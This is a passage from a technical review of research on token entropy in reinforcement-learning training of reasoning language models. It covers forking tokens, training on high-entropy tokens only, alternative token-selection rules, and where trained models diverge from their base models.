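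The table shows two sudden drops in overlap with the base model, with plateaus around them, though Wang and colleagues describe the change as gradual. The overlap fell by almost 6 points between steps 112 and 160 and again between steps 800 and 864, but hardly moved between steps 160 and 800. The label "840" comes after 864 and is probably a misprint for a later step, since both columns would then run smoothly from 864 to 1,280.

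The overlap shows where the models had high entropy, but not which tokens they gave the highest probability. If the base model gives "so" a 60% probability and "but" 40%, and the trained model reverses these probabilities, the entropy is the same. Finding the positions where training changed the most likely token requires comparing the two models' distributions directly.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the positions by their entropy in the base model and found that, after training, entropy had risen most on average in the groups where it was already highest. Some of this pattern would appear even if training shifted the logits equally at every position, because the same shift changes entropy less where one token is nearly certain.

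Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* that the pattern depends on the stage of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using several of DAPO's changes. Early on, accuracy rose quickly and average entropy fell, especially at tokens irrelevant to the problem. Garbled text and mixed languages also became rarer. Later, when progress was slow, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update, and the larger changes were mainly at high-entropy positions.

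The training recipe can also destroy the usual pattern, in which only a minority of tokens have high entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that had this pattern before it was trained with a strong reward for entropy at every position. Afterwards, nearly every token had high entropy and the output was largely meaningless.

### Earlier definitions based on outcomes

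Before Wang and colleagues defined decisive tokens by entropy, other researchers identified them by their effect on whether the answer was correct. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) searches wrong solutions for tokens after which no sampled continuation reaches the right answer. These critical tokens often differ from those human annotators marked as the error. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct answer.

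Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, defined a forking token as one that leads to a very different outcome if exchanged for a probable alternative. At each token position in one answer from GPT-3.5, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for positions where the distribution of answers changed abruptly.

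The test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of those on a general knowledge benchmark, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flip puzzle. Some forks were obvious, such as one where the correct actress was the most likely final answer until the model wrote another actress's first name. After that, it almost always gave the wrong answer. Others were surprising, such as one in a GSM8K problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

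This method used about a million tokens per answer, which cost around two dollars, so Bigelow and colleagues tested only about 30 questions per task. Entropy takes far less compute to measure, because the model already computes the next-token distribution when it generates each token. Later researchers have often treated high entropy as enough to identify a forking token. For example, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines "decision points" as positions where entropy exceeds a threshold.

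### Consequential choices and choices of wording

Uncertainty and consequences are related by a simple calculation. Suppose a model samples a token that had probability p. Let S_after be its chance of reaching the right answer once it has written that token, and S_other its average chance if it had written something else. Its chance before sampling was the weighted average of the two, so

S_before − S_after = (1 − p) · (S_other − S_after)

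The token can therefore change the chance of success by at most 1 − p. If p is 0.99, the largest possible change is one percentage point. A single token can have a large effect only if the model was uncertain or happened to sample an unlikely token.

A near-certain token can still be wrong, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* notes some overconfident errors at low entropy. When this happens, the model's chance of success must already have been low before it wrote the token.

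Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, seem at first to contradict this. They sampled 64 continuations from every position in 1,610 answers by seven models, stopping early when an answer looked beyond recovery. They labelled a token a cliff if the measured success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise, so the smallest drop that counted was 18 points. In Qwen3-8B's answers, 47.9% of cliffs were tokens the model had given a probability of at least 99%.

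A real drop at such a token cannot exceed one point, so these cliffs must be almost entirely sampling noise, unless the continuations came from a different distribution than the one used to calculate the entropy. The test covered so many tokens that noise could push some past the threshold. Ko and colleagues' results from fresh samples are consistent with this explanation. They took wrong answers to MATH500 problems and resampled from just before or just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B, where only 22% of cliffs were near-certain tokens, 54% of continuations succeeded without the cliff token and 27% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 45% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

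The Llama results support the idea that consequential choices happen at uncertain positions. Positions with an entropy above 0.056 made up about a third of all tokens but 78% of the cliffs. But most high-entropy tokens are not decisive individually. Ko and colleagues found only 709 cliffs in the 1,610 answers, fewer than one for every two answers, while a top-20% rule marks 200 forking tokens in an answer of 1,000 tokens. Their test misses small drops and all improvements, but the gap is too large for those omissions to explain.

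One reason for the gap is that entropy counts synonyms as different options. If a model gives "So", "Thus" and "Therefore" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09 nats, well above the 0.672 threshold, even if the same step follows all three. If it gives a sound method a probability of 0.9 and one that fails 0.1, the entropy is only 0.33 nats, although one answer in ten will be wrong. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) describes "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" as highly substitutable. These words were among the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the prompt contained different hints about the answer, but the increases and decreases affected largely the same words.

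Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with tokens in planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". They identified these phrases as groups of three to five words that recur across many successful solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the other high-entropy tokens varied only the phrasing or the calculation. The 10% figure may be too low, because the method would miss a change of plan expressed in unusual words.

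The effect of a high-entropy token also depends on where it comes in the answer. Deng and colleagues replaced individual tokens with the most probable alternative and sampled 32 continuations from each version. Entropy was high near both the beginning and the end of an answer. However, replacing early tokens changed accuracy considerably, while replacing late ones had little effect.

High-entropy tokens also don't necessarily hold the information needed for the answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by deleting parts of a model's reasoning and making it answer from what remains. On AIME 2025, keeping the sentences with the highest average entropy worked worse than keeping random ones in all six models. Another test kept individual tokens together with the model's original internal representations of them,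 and numbers were the most useful tokens in mathematics. Numbers usually have low entropy because the preceding text largely determines them, but the model still needs them to work out the answer.

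## Does training only on the uncertain tokens work as well?

Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn to reason by training only on forking tokens, the ones it generates at its most uncertain positions, even though most of these tokens do not individually decide an answer. They removed the other 80% of tokens from the training objective, and their models scored as well as or better than with training on all tokens. In most later comparisons, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the restriction did little harm, but it brought no consistent gain.

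### The masked objective

Wang and colleagues started from DAPO and added one factor to its objective:

J = (1/Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[Hᵢₜ ≥ τ] · min[ r·A, clip(r, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high)·A ]

Here Hᵢₜ is the token entropy at position t of answer i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is the 80th percentile of entropy in the batch.

After the model's answers are scored, the training software computes the entropy at every position, finds the threshold, and sets the loss to zero for every token whose entropy is below it. The remaining tokens keep their answer's advantage. Because one threshold applies to the whole batch, an answer with many high-entropy tokens contributes more than a fifth of its tokens, and an answer with few contributes less.

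The objective still divides by the total number of tokens, including the excluded ones, so the gradient is smaller than if it were averaged over only the selected tokens. This should matter little, since Adam rescales gradients.

The mask saves little computation, since the model still has to generate every token. Training on only the uncertain tokens can still change the model's predictions at the other positions, because all positions share the same parameters.

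### What the masked models scored

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The masked and ordinary runs used the same settings, including a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers to each question.

| Model | Tokens in the loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average answer length |
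|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| 32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |
| 14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| 14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| 8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| 8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |

On AIME 2024 and 2025, the mask added 7.71 and 11.04 points for the largest model, 5.21 and 4.79 for the middle one, and 1.25 and 0.83 for the smallest. Scores on the other benchmarks changed less. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gained 0.5 points on MATH500, where it already scored 94.4% with ordinary training, and 0.1 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. It scored only 45.7% on Minerva with ordinary training, so the small gain was not due to a lack of room for improvement.

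Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens used for training. The smallest model did about equally well with the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The two larger models did slightly worse with the top 10% than with the top 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. When the smallest model trained only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance fell substantially. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

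The 32-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics, also did better with the mask on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, though the scores fluctuated so much during training that Wang and colleagues smoothed the curves. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B. Because it solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B, then used the remaining problems for reinforcement learning. The masked run again did better, but both runs scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

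### Why dropping most tokens changes so little

Ordinary training already learns mostly from uncertain positions. If the model samples token a, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits is eₐ − p, where p is the list of next-token probabilities and eₐ is a list with a 1 for token a and zeros elsewhere. The squared length of this gradient is

‖eₐ − p‖² = 1 − 2pₐ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

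The model samples token a with probability pₐ, so the expected value is

1 − 2Σⱼ pⱼ² + Σⱼ pⱼ² = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this is about 0.02. If they are equally likely, it is 0.5, about 25 times as much.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the mask removes. Since −ln p is never less than 1 − p, entropy is never less than 1 − Σp², the expected squared gradient. Half of the positions that Wang and colleagues measured had an entropy below 0.01, so the expected squared gradient at each of them is also below 0.01. If it is 0.5 at a typical forking position, the half of tokens with the lowest entropy contributes at most about a twentieth as much as the fifth with the highest.

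These figures describe gradients at the logits, but training changes the parameters. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on selecting tokens by the size of their gradients, measured the parameter gradients for two answers during a DAPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gradient of a token's log-probability grew roughly in proportion to the entropy at its position, so the pattern seems to hold for parameter gradients too. Still, low-entropy tokens could matter more than the size of their gradients suggests, because many small gradients in a consistent direction can add up.

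A low-entropy position can still produce a large gradient when the model samples the unlikely token. At the 0.99 to 0.01 position, the squared gradient is 0.0002 if the model samples the likely token and 1.96 if it samples the unlikely one. The unlikely token accounts for 99% of the expected value, although the model samples it only once in a hundred draws. Without squaring, its gradient is 1.40, about twice the 0.71 at an even split. The entropy mask discards these large gradients along with the tiny ones, because the entropy at the position is only 0.056 nats whichever token the model samples.

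A second reason the mask has little effect is that the tokens are redundant. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a random fifth of the tokens gives the same gradient on average as all of them, but with more noise. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets with DAPO on the Qwen3-8B base model. In one set of experiments, training on a random 20% of tokens gave an average accuracy of 42.6%, against 43.6% with all tokens. In another, with more training data and different test sets, the scores were 33.7% and 34.4%. A random fifth contains only about a fifth of the forking tokens, so the model can evidently learn nearly as well without most of them. Good results from training on 20% of tokens are therefore not in themselves evidence that those tokens are special.

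The better evidence that high-entropy tokens matter is that accuracy declines when training leaves them out, but the decline was smaller in another test. Lv, Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Its average accuracy rose from 13.0% to 35.8%, compared with 41.1% after training on all tokens. Training on the low-entropy tokens alone thus produced 81% of the full gain. Some of that gain may come from learning to present answers properly, as the model solved only 23% of the MATH500 problems before this training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that low-entropy tokens contribute minimally.

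### How solid is the improvement?

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points means solving about three more problems. With 16 answers to each problem, sampling error in one model's score is at most about 2.3 points, so chance variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the largest gain.

Luck in training is harder to rule out. Two runs with the same settings sample different answers during training and can end up with different abilities. Wang and colleagues report one score for each setting, without error bars or the number of training runs. Models trained with the mask score higher in all six AIME comparisons, but the 2024 and 2025 scores come from the same models, so these amount to only three comparisons between trained models. The apparent trend with model size is based on the same three.

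Answer length also complicates the comparison. The masked models wrote longer answers, by 24% at 32 billion parameters, 61% at 14 billion and 37% at 8 billion, which gave them more room to work through and check a problem. Length alone cannot explain the gains, since the 8-billion model barely improved despite writing much longer answers, while the 32-billion model improved most with the smallest relative increase in length. But a comparison at equal length would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning per token.

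Three later papers compared the entropy rule with ordinary training. One of them, *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used GRPO on Qwen2.5 base models. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

| Base model and algorithm | All tokens | High-entropy tokens only | Source |
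|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 34.39 | 34.35 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 41.06 | 40.01 | Lv, Zhang and Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 38.81 | 39.59 | Lv, Zhang and Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 48.47 | 48.81 | Lv, Zhang and Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.45 | 46.43 | Lv, Zhang and Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 12.15 | 11.64 | Lv, Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 18.53 | 17.86 | Lv, Zheng and colleagues |
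| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.05 | 29.88 | Lv, Zheng and colleagues |

The entropy rule scored higher in three of these comparisons and lower in five, usually by about a point or less. Lv, Zhang and Zhang also tested it on programming and common-sense questions. Across their 12 comparisons, it scored higher than ordinary training six times and lower six times, and averaged 0.3 points lower.

Only Li and colleagues averaged over repeated runs. Their high-entropy runs matched ordinary training on average, with a spread of ±1.1 points, but the pattern across benchmarks was the opposite of Wang and colleagues'. Accuracy on AIME fell from 5.8% to 1.8%, while accuracy on MATH rose from 71.8% to 74.4%. The AIME drop amounts to about one problem in 30. In the same table, training on random tokens raised the AIME score to 8.1%, which suggests that differences of a few points on this test mean little.

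The two papers by Lv and co-authors each used only one random seed, so no individual difference they report is reliable. Lv, Zheng and colleagues also found that models masked under the entropy rule wrote slightly shorter answers than ordinary ones at all three sizes, although a limit of 4,096 tokens left less room for answers to grow.

These results do not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who also found almost no gain at 8 billion parameters. Their large gains came at 14 and 32 billion, sizes that these reruns do not cover. There is therefore fairly good evidence that masking does little harm to small models' performance, but the claim that it improves large models still depends on one comparison at each size.

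Shi and Gao (2025) also applied the rule outside mathematics. In *EARL*, they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Uncertainty was even more concentrated there, with entropy below 0.15 nats at more than 80% of positions. The uncertain tokens included keywords such as "if" and "assign". Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shi and Gao set the threshold separately for each answer, so every answer contributed the same share of its tokens. Given five attempts, the model produced working designs for 68.9% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier system. However, they also built a new data set, fine-tuned the model on it and designed a more detailed reward, so the comparison does not show how much the rule contributed.

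### Adding the size of the reward signal

A token's effect on training depends on its gradient and on the coefficient that multiplies it. Entropy doesn't measure this coefficient, which depends on the advantage and drops to zero when clipping applies. Two tokens at equally uncertain positions can therefore have very different effects.

Suppose only one of 16 answers is correct. Its advantage is about +3.87, while each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.26. A token in the correct answer therefore has 15 times the effect of a token with the same entropy in a wrong answer. The entropy rule doesn't account for this difference, and some of the 20% of tokens it selects can have zero gradient because of clipping.

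Lv, Zhang and Zhang score each token by its entropy multiplied by the absolute value of this coefficient, and train on the top 20%. In all 12 of their matched comparisons, this rule, GMTS, beat both the entropy rule, by an average of 1.4 points, and ordinary training, by an average of 1.1 points. Each result comes from one seed, so the consistency is more persuasive than the size of any gain. They also report 56.1% for Qwen3-8B, against 54.2% for the entropy rule, but they took the 54.2% from Wang and colleagues, whose runs allowed answers five times as long.

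The advantage of GMTS was greatest when few tokens were kept. Trained with DAPO on only the top 10% of tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 40.9% with GMTS and 37.9% with the entropy rule. The entropy rule's score is three points below ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues' finding that the exact share of tokens kept hardly matters does not hold for every model.

GMTS does not always rank tokens by gradient size. Lv, Zhang and Zhang prove that entropy and gradient size become proportional on a logarithmic scale as the sampled token's probability approaches 1. The proof does not cover an unlikely token sampled at a position where the model is confident, which has a large gradient but low entropy. GMTS, like the entropy rule, gives such a token a low score.

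### Measuring surprise relative to uncertainty

Lv, Zheng and colleagues designed a measure that does distinguish the likely token from the unlikely one. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is its probability, and entropy is the average surprisal at a position. Their Relative Surprisal Index (RSI) compares the two:

RSI = 1 + (ln p) / H

The index is 0 for a token with average surprisal, close to 1 for a much more predictable token, and negative for a more surprising one. Their method trains only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit. The lower limit removes tokens with at least seven times the average surprisal, because Yang and colleagues had warned that unlikely tokens can dominate and destabilise the updates. The upper limit removes highly predictable tokens.

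This filter probably keeps many more tokens than the top-20% rule. In a choice between two tokens, an upper limit of 0.8 removes the likelier token only if its probability is above about 98%, and a limit of 0.9 only if it is above about 99.99%.

The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 14.3%, 21.8% and 31.2% on six AIME and AMC contests. These scores are 2.6, 4.0 and 1.4 points higher than with the entropy rule, and 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain came from the easier AMC problems, and the improvement over GRPO on AIME was at most 0.7 points. The answers also became shorter, by 23% for the largest model, so scores can improve without the longer answers that Wang and colleagues observed.

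These gains are probably overstated. Lv, Zheng and colleagues tried three upper limits for each model size and used the one that scored best on the same benchmarks, which was different for each size. With a limit of 0.9 for every size, the gains over GRPO would have been 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points.

Their ablations suggest that both limits matter. When the 3-billion-parameter model also trained on the very surprising tokens, its score fell from 21.8% to 18.5%, the same as with GRPO. When it trained on the very predictable tokens instead, its score fell to 19.1%. A simpler filter that kept tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the score to 16.2%. Removing every likely token evidently hurts performance, even though these tokens have small gradients.

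### Giving surprising tokens more weight

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all tokens but changes their weights to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model becomes so certain during training that its sampled answers hardly differ. Wang and colleagues also suggest entropy as an explanation for their results. Training on the top 20% of tokens kept average entropy higher than their other settings did, which they think helped the model explore.

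Luo and colleagues calculate how one small update changes the entropy at a position. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, reinforcing the likely token lowers entropy by about 0.0009 per unit of advantage and step size, while reinforcing the unlikely token raises it by about 0.090. The second effect is about a hundred times as large, but the model samples the likely token 99 times as often, so the two cancel on average. They prove that the effects cancel for any distribution. Entropy therefore falls only if the likely tokens occur disproportionately in answers with positive advantages.

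Because the balance is so close, a small adjustment can reverse the trend. The method finds the 10% most surprising tokens in answers with positive advantages and multiplies their weight by 1.1 whenever average entropy is below 0.3. In a 5,000-step run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training brought entropy close to zero within about 1,000 steps, and AIME accuracy stopped improving at about that time. With the adjustment, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy kept rising until the end of the run.

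Luo and colleagues report higher scores with reweighting than with the top-20% rule for all three models where they compare the two, but they took the rule's scores from earlier papers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the six-benchmark average is 54.4% with reweighting and 47.9% with the top-20% rule. Their own run without reweighting scored 49.1%, so at least 1.2 points of the 6.5-point gap come from other differences in training. For Qwen3-8B, the average is 62.0% with reweighting, 57.6% with the top-20% rule and 58.5% in their own run without reweighting. The fairer measure is the gain over their own runs, which is 5.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

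The methods treat unlikely tokens in very different ways. The table applies them to three tokens in a correct answer.

| | Likely token, 0.99 to 0.01 | Unlikely token, same position | Either token, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient at the logits | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 0.5 |
| Top 20% by entropy | Removes it | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Entropy × coefficient (GMTS) | Low score | Low score | High score |
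| RSI | 0.82, so the upper limit decides | −81, removes it | 0, keeps it |
| Surprisal reweighting | Normal weight | Extra weight when entropy is low | Depends on the batch |

It is unclear whether unlikely tokens help or harm, since RSI removes them, surprisal reweighting strengthens some of them, and both reportedly bring gains. These results may be compatible because RSI removes unlikely tokens from both correct and wrong answers, while Luo and colleagues strengthen them only in correct ones. The harm might come from wrong answers, where making an unlikely token even less likely makes the model still more certain. But when Luo and colleagues also reduced the weight of surprising tokens in wrong answers, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose only from 54.4% to 54.5%.

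### Looking at attention instead

Li and colleagues measure how widely the model draws on the earlier text instead of how uncertain it is about the next token. The model assigns attention weights to earlier positions when it computes a token. Attention entropy is low if a few positions receive most of the weight and high if the weight is widely spread. They average the weights over the attention heads in one layer and divide the entropy by its maximum for that length of text. The result is nearly unrelated to token entropy, with a correlation of −0.19 over about 98,000 tokens.

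Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but averaged 31.7%, below the 33.7% for random tokens. When training used the highest 20%, five of eight runs collapsed into very short or incoherent answers. The other three averaged 35.8% and did unusually well on AIME, scoring 12.3% against 5.8% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that selecting only the successful runs overstates the method's performance.

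Li and colleagues therefore kept all tokens but gradually shifted the weighting from those with low attention entropy to those with high attention entropy. This raised the average to between 37.2% and 37.4%, depending on which layer supplied the attention weights, compared with about 34.4% for both ordinary training and training on high-entropy tokens. The three-point gain is several times the spread between repeated runs. They report that the method also raised the average and the AIME score on Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B. It is the best-supported improvement among these alternatives, though they tested only Qwen models and one training recipe.

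The reverse schedule, which favoured high attention entropy first, had almost as high an average, 36.9%, but scored 3.8% on AIME instead of 9.8%. A constant preference for low attention entropy gave no improvement, and a constant preference for high attention entropy gave about half the improvement of the changing weights. The most useful tokens may therefore differ between early and late training, in which case no fixed 20% of tokens would be right throughout.

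## Where does the trained model decide differently from the base model?

To find where training changed a model's choices, researchers run the base model and the trained model on the same text and compare their next-token distributions, since token entropy doesn't show this. The distributions are nearly the same at most positions. If the base model uses the trained model's tokens at the remaining positions, usually less than a tenth of the text, it reaches most or all of the trained model's accuracy.

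### Measuring the difference at one position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P is the base model's next-token distribution, Q is the trained model's, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they have no token in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same whichever model comes first, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability.

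Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how much training shifts the token probabilities at a position, which is different from whether it changes the most likely token. Suppose two tokens compete at a position. If training shifts their probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10, the JS divergence is about 0.10, the level above which Meng and colleagues usually counted a position as high-divergence. A shift from 99:1 to 95:5 gives less than 0.01. A shift from 60:40 to 40:60 gives only 0.02, even though it changes the most likely token. At about 30% of the high-divergence positions, the base and trained models had the same top token.

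The sampling settings also affect the measured divergence. Meng and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 70% and discards the rest, and they compared the distributions after this cut. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, only that token remains in both distributions and the divergence is zero. The cut can also magnify a small change. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 69% and 31%, and the trained model gives them 71% and 29%, the cut removes the second token only from the trained model's distribution, and the divergence jumps to 0.12. When they repeated the measurement on the full distributions, most positions still had a divergence near zero.

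### How many positions change

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. In the trained models' own answers to the AIME 2024 problems, divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, even though DAPO had no KL penalty.

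DAPO's looser upper clip seems to explain part of the difference between the recipes. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO twice, once with an upper clip of 0.28 and once with 0.2. Training with the tighter clip changed fewer positions, but its largest changes were bigger. Most positions were also nearly unchanged in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for almost twice as many steps.

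When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 42,000 answers distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SFT produced many more high-divergence positions than reinforcement learning had, with larger changes, throughout the answers. They show this as curves and give no percentage. As with the weights, part of the contrast may arise because the SFT text came from another model. In a separate comparison with equal data and steps, SFT also moved the weights 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did in the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.9 times as far in the 7-billion-parameter one.

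In the RLVR models, average divergence from the base model was highest at the start of an answer, where the model settles on an approach. It fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Knowing the token is not enough to tell whether a position changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

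The positions where the trained model diverges most from the base model only partly overlap with the forking tokens. The base model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions, but it was uncertain at some of them. DAPO changed the distribution both at uncertain positions and at positions where the base model had been confident of a different token. Changes in SimpleRL and in the DAPO run with the tighter clip were more concentrated at uncertain positions. This fits the finding that unlikely tokens gain probability more slowly under a tighter clip.

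Entropy is still a good predictor of where a conservative recipe will make changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained with GRPO, and marked the 10% of positions where the KL divergence between the two was largest. When a marked position was paired at random with an unmarked one, the marked position had the higher base-model entropy about 95% of the time. A classifier using several measures of the base model's confidence could find 90% of the marked positions, but around 40% of the positions it flagged were false alarms.

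### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues had the two models generate answers jointly, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model generates the answer, except that the next token is sampled from the trained model's distribution whenever the JS divergence between the two models' distributions is above a threshold. After each token, both models continue from the same text. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the answer and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions.

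The table shows results on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per problem. At many high-divergence positions, the other model supplies the same token, so the table counts only swaps that changed the text.

| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of the answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
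| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping 38 of SimpleRL's tokens into an answer made the base model as accurate as the SimpleRL model, and swapping 29 of the base model's tokens into a SimpleRL answer undid SimpleRL's gain. DAPO's gain was larger and took more swaps to transfer or remove. On AIME 2025, 13 swaps per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%.

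Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps, after which the main model finished the answer alone. Accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more of the trained model's tokens, and even the first few helped. The gain therefore seems to come from many choices rather than a single decisive one.

Part of the forward result follows from the procedure. At a threshold of zero, the trained model would supply the token wherever the two distributions differed at all, so the mixture would simply be the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove a more general statement for a rule that uses KL divergence:

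KL(mixture ‖ trained model) ≤ ε · E[N₀]

where ε is the threshold and E[N₀] is the expected number of positions at which the base model still supplies the token. With a threshold of 0.03 and about 900 such positions, roughly the numbers in the SimpleRL test, the limit is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. But the divergence at most of those positions is far below the threshold, so the mixture is probably much closer to the trained model than the limit suggests. It is therefore unsurprising that enough swaps recover the trained model's accuracy. The informative result is how few swaps that takes.

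*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports a version of this test on four pairs of base and trained models, using MATH-500 and always generating the most likely token. Wherever the two models' top choices differed, the trained model's token replaced the base model's. The accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, but this is not evidence about which tokens matter, because without randomness the rule reproduces the trained model's answer word for word. The test does show that the top choices differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions.

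As a control, the same paper inserted random tokens from the base model's 20 most likely candidates, which gave no improvement over the base model. This is a weak control because most of those candidates would be poor continuations. A more useful experiment used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another, and improved on the base model in the remaining two. The base model's uncertainty can therefore be a good guide to where to swap tokens.

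The trained model still supplied the tokens, and in the cross-sampling experiments it also helped determine where they were used. These results trace the gain to a minority of token choices, but they don't show that the base model could have made those choices by itself.

It is also unclear what many of the swaps do. Meng and colleagues examined the base model's tokens that undid the gain and found that most were sensible continuations, and many meant much the same as the tokens they replaced. Some swaps may help by shifting the text towards a style in which the model reasons better, rather than by correcting a step in the argument.

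Meng and colleagues tested whether training works better with more weight on the few positions that may account for its gains. They trained the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO and measured how much each update had just changed the distribution at each position. One set of runs gave up to 15% more weight to the tokens that were changing most, and another gave them up to 15% less. The two averaged 45.1% and 44.9% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DAPO, with three runs of each. Since opposite weightings brought nearly the same improvement, it can't have come from concentrating on the tokens that were changing most.

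### Which tokens does training promote?

At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top choice was usually a token the base model already ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. For SimpleRL, in lists of two or more top candidates, an average of more than 80% of the trained model's candidates were also on the base model's list. In the four model pairs from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, the trained model's top choice had an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4 in the base model at positions where their top choices differed.

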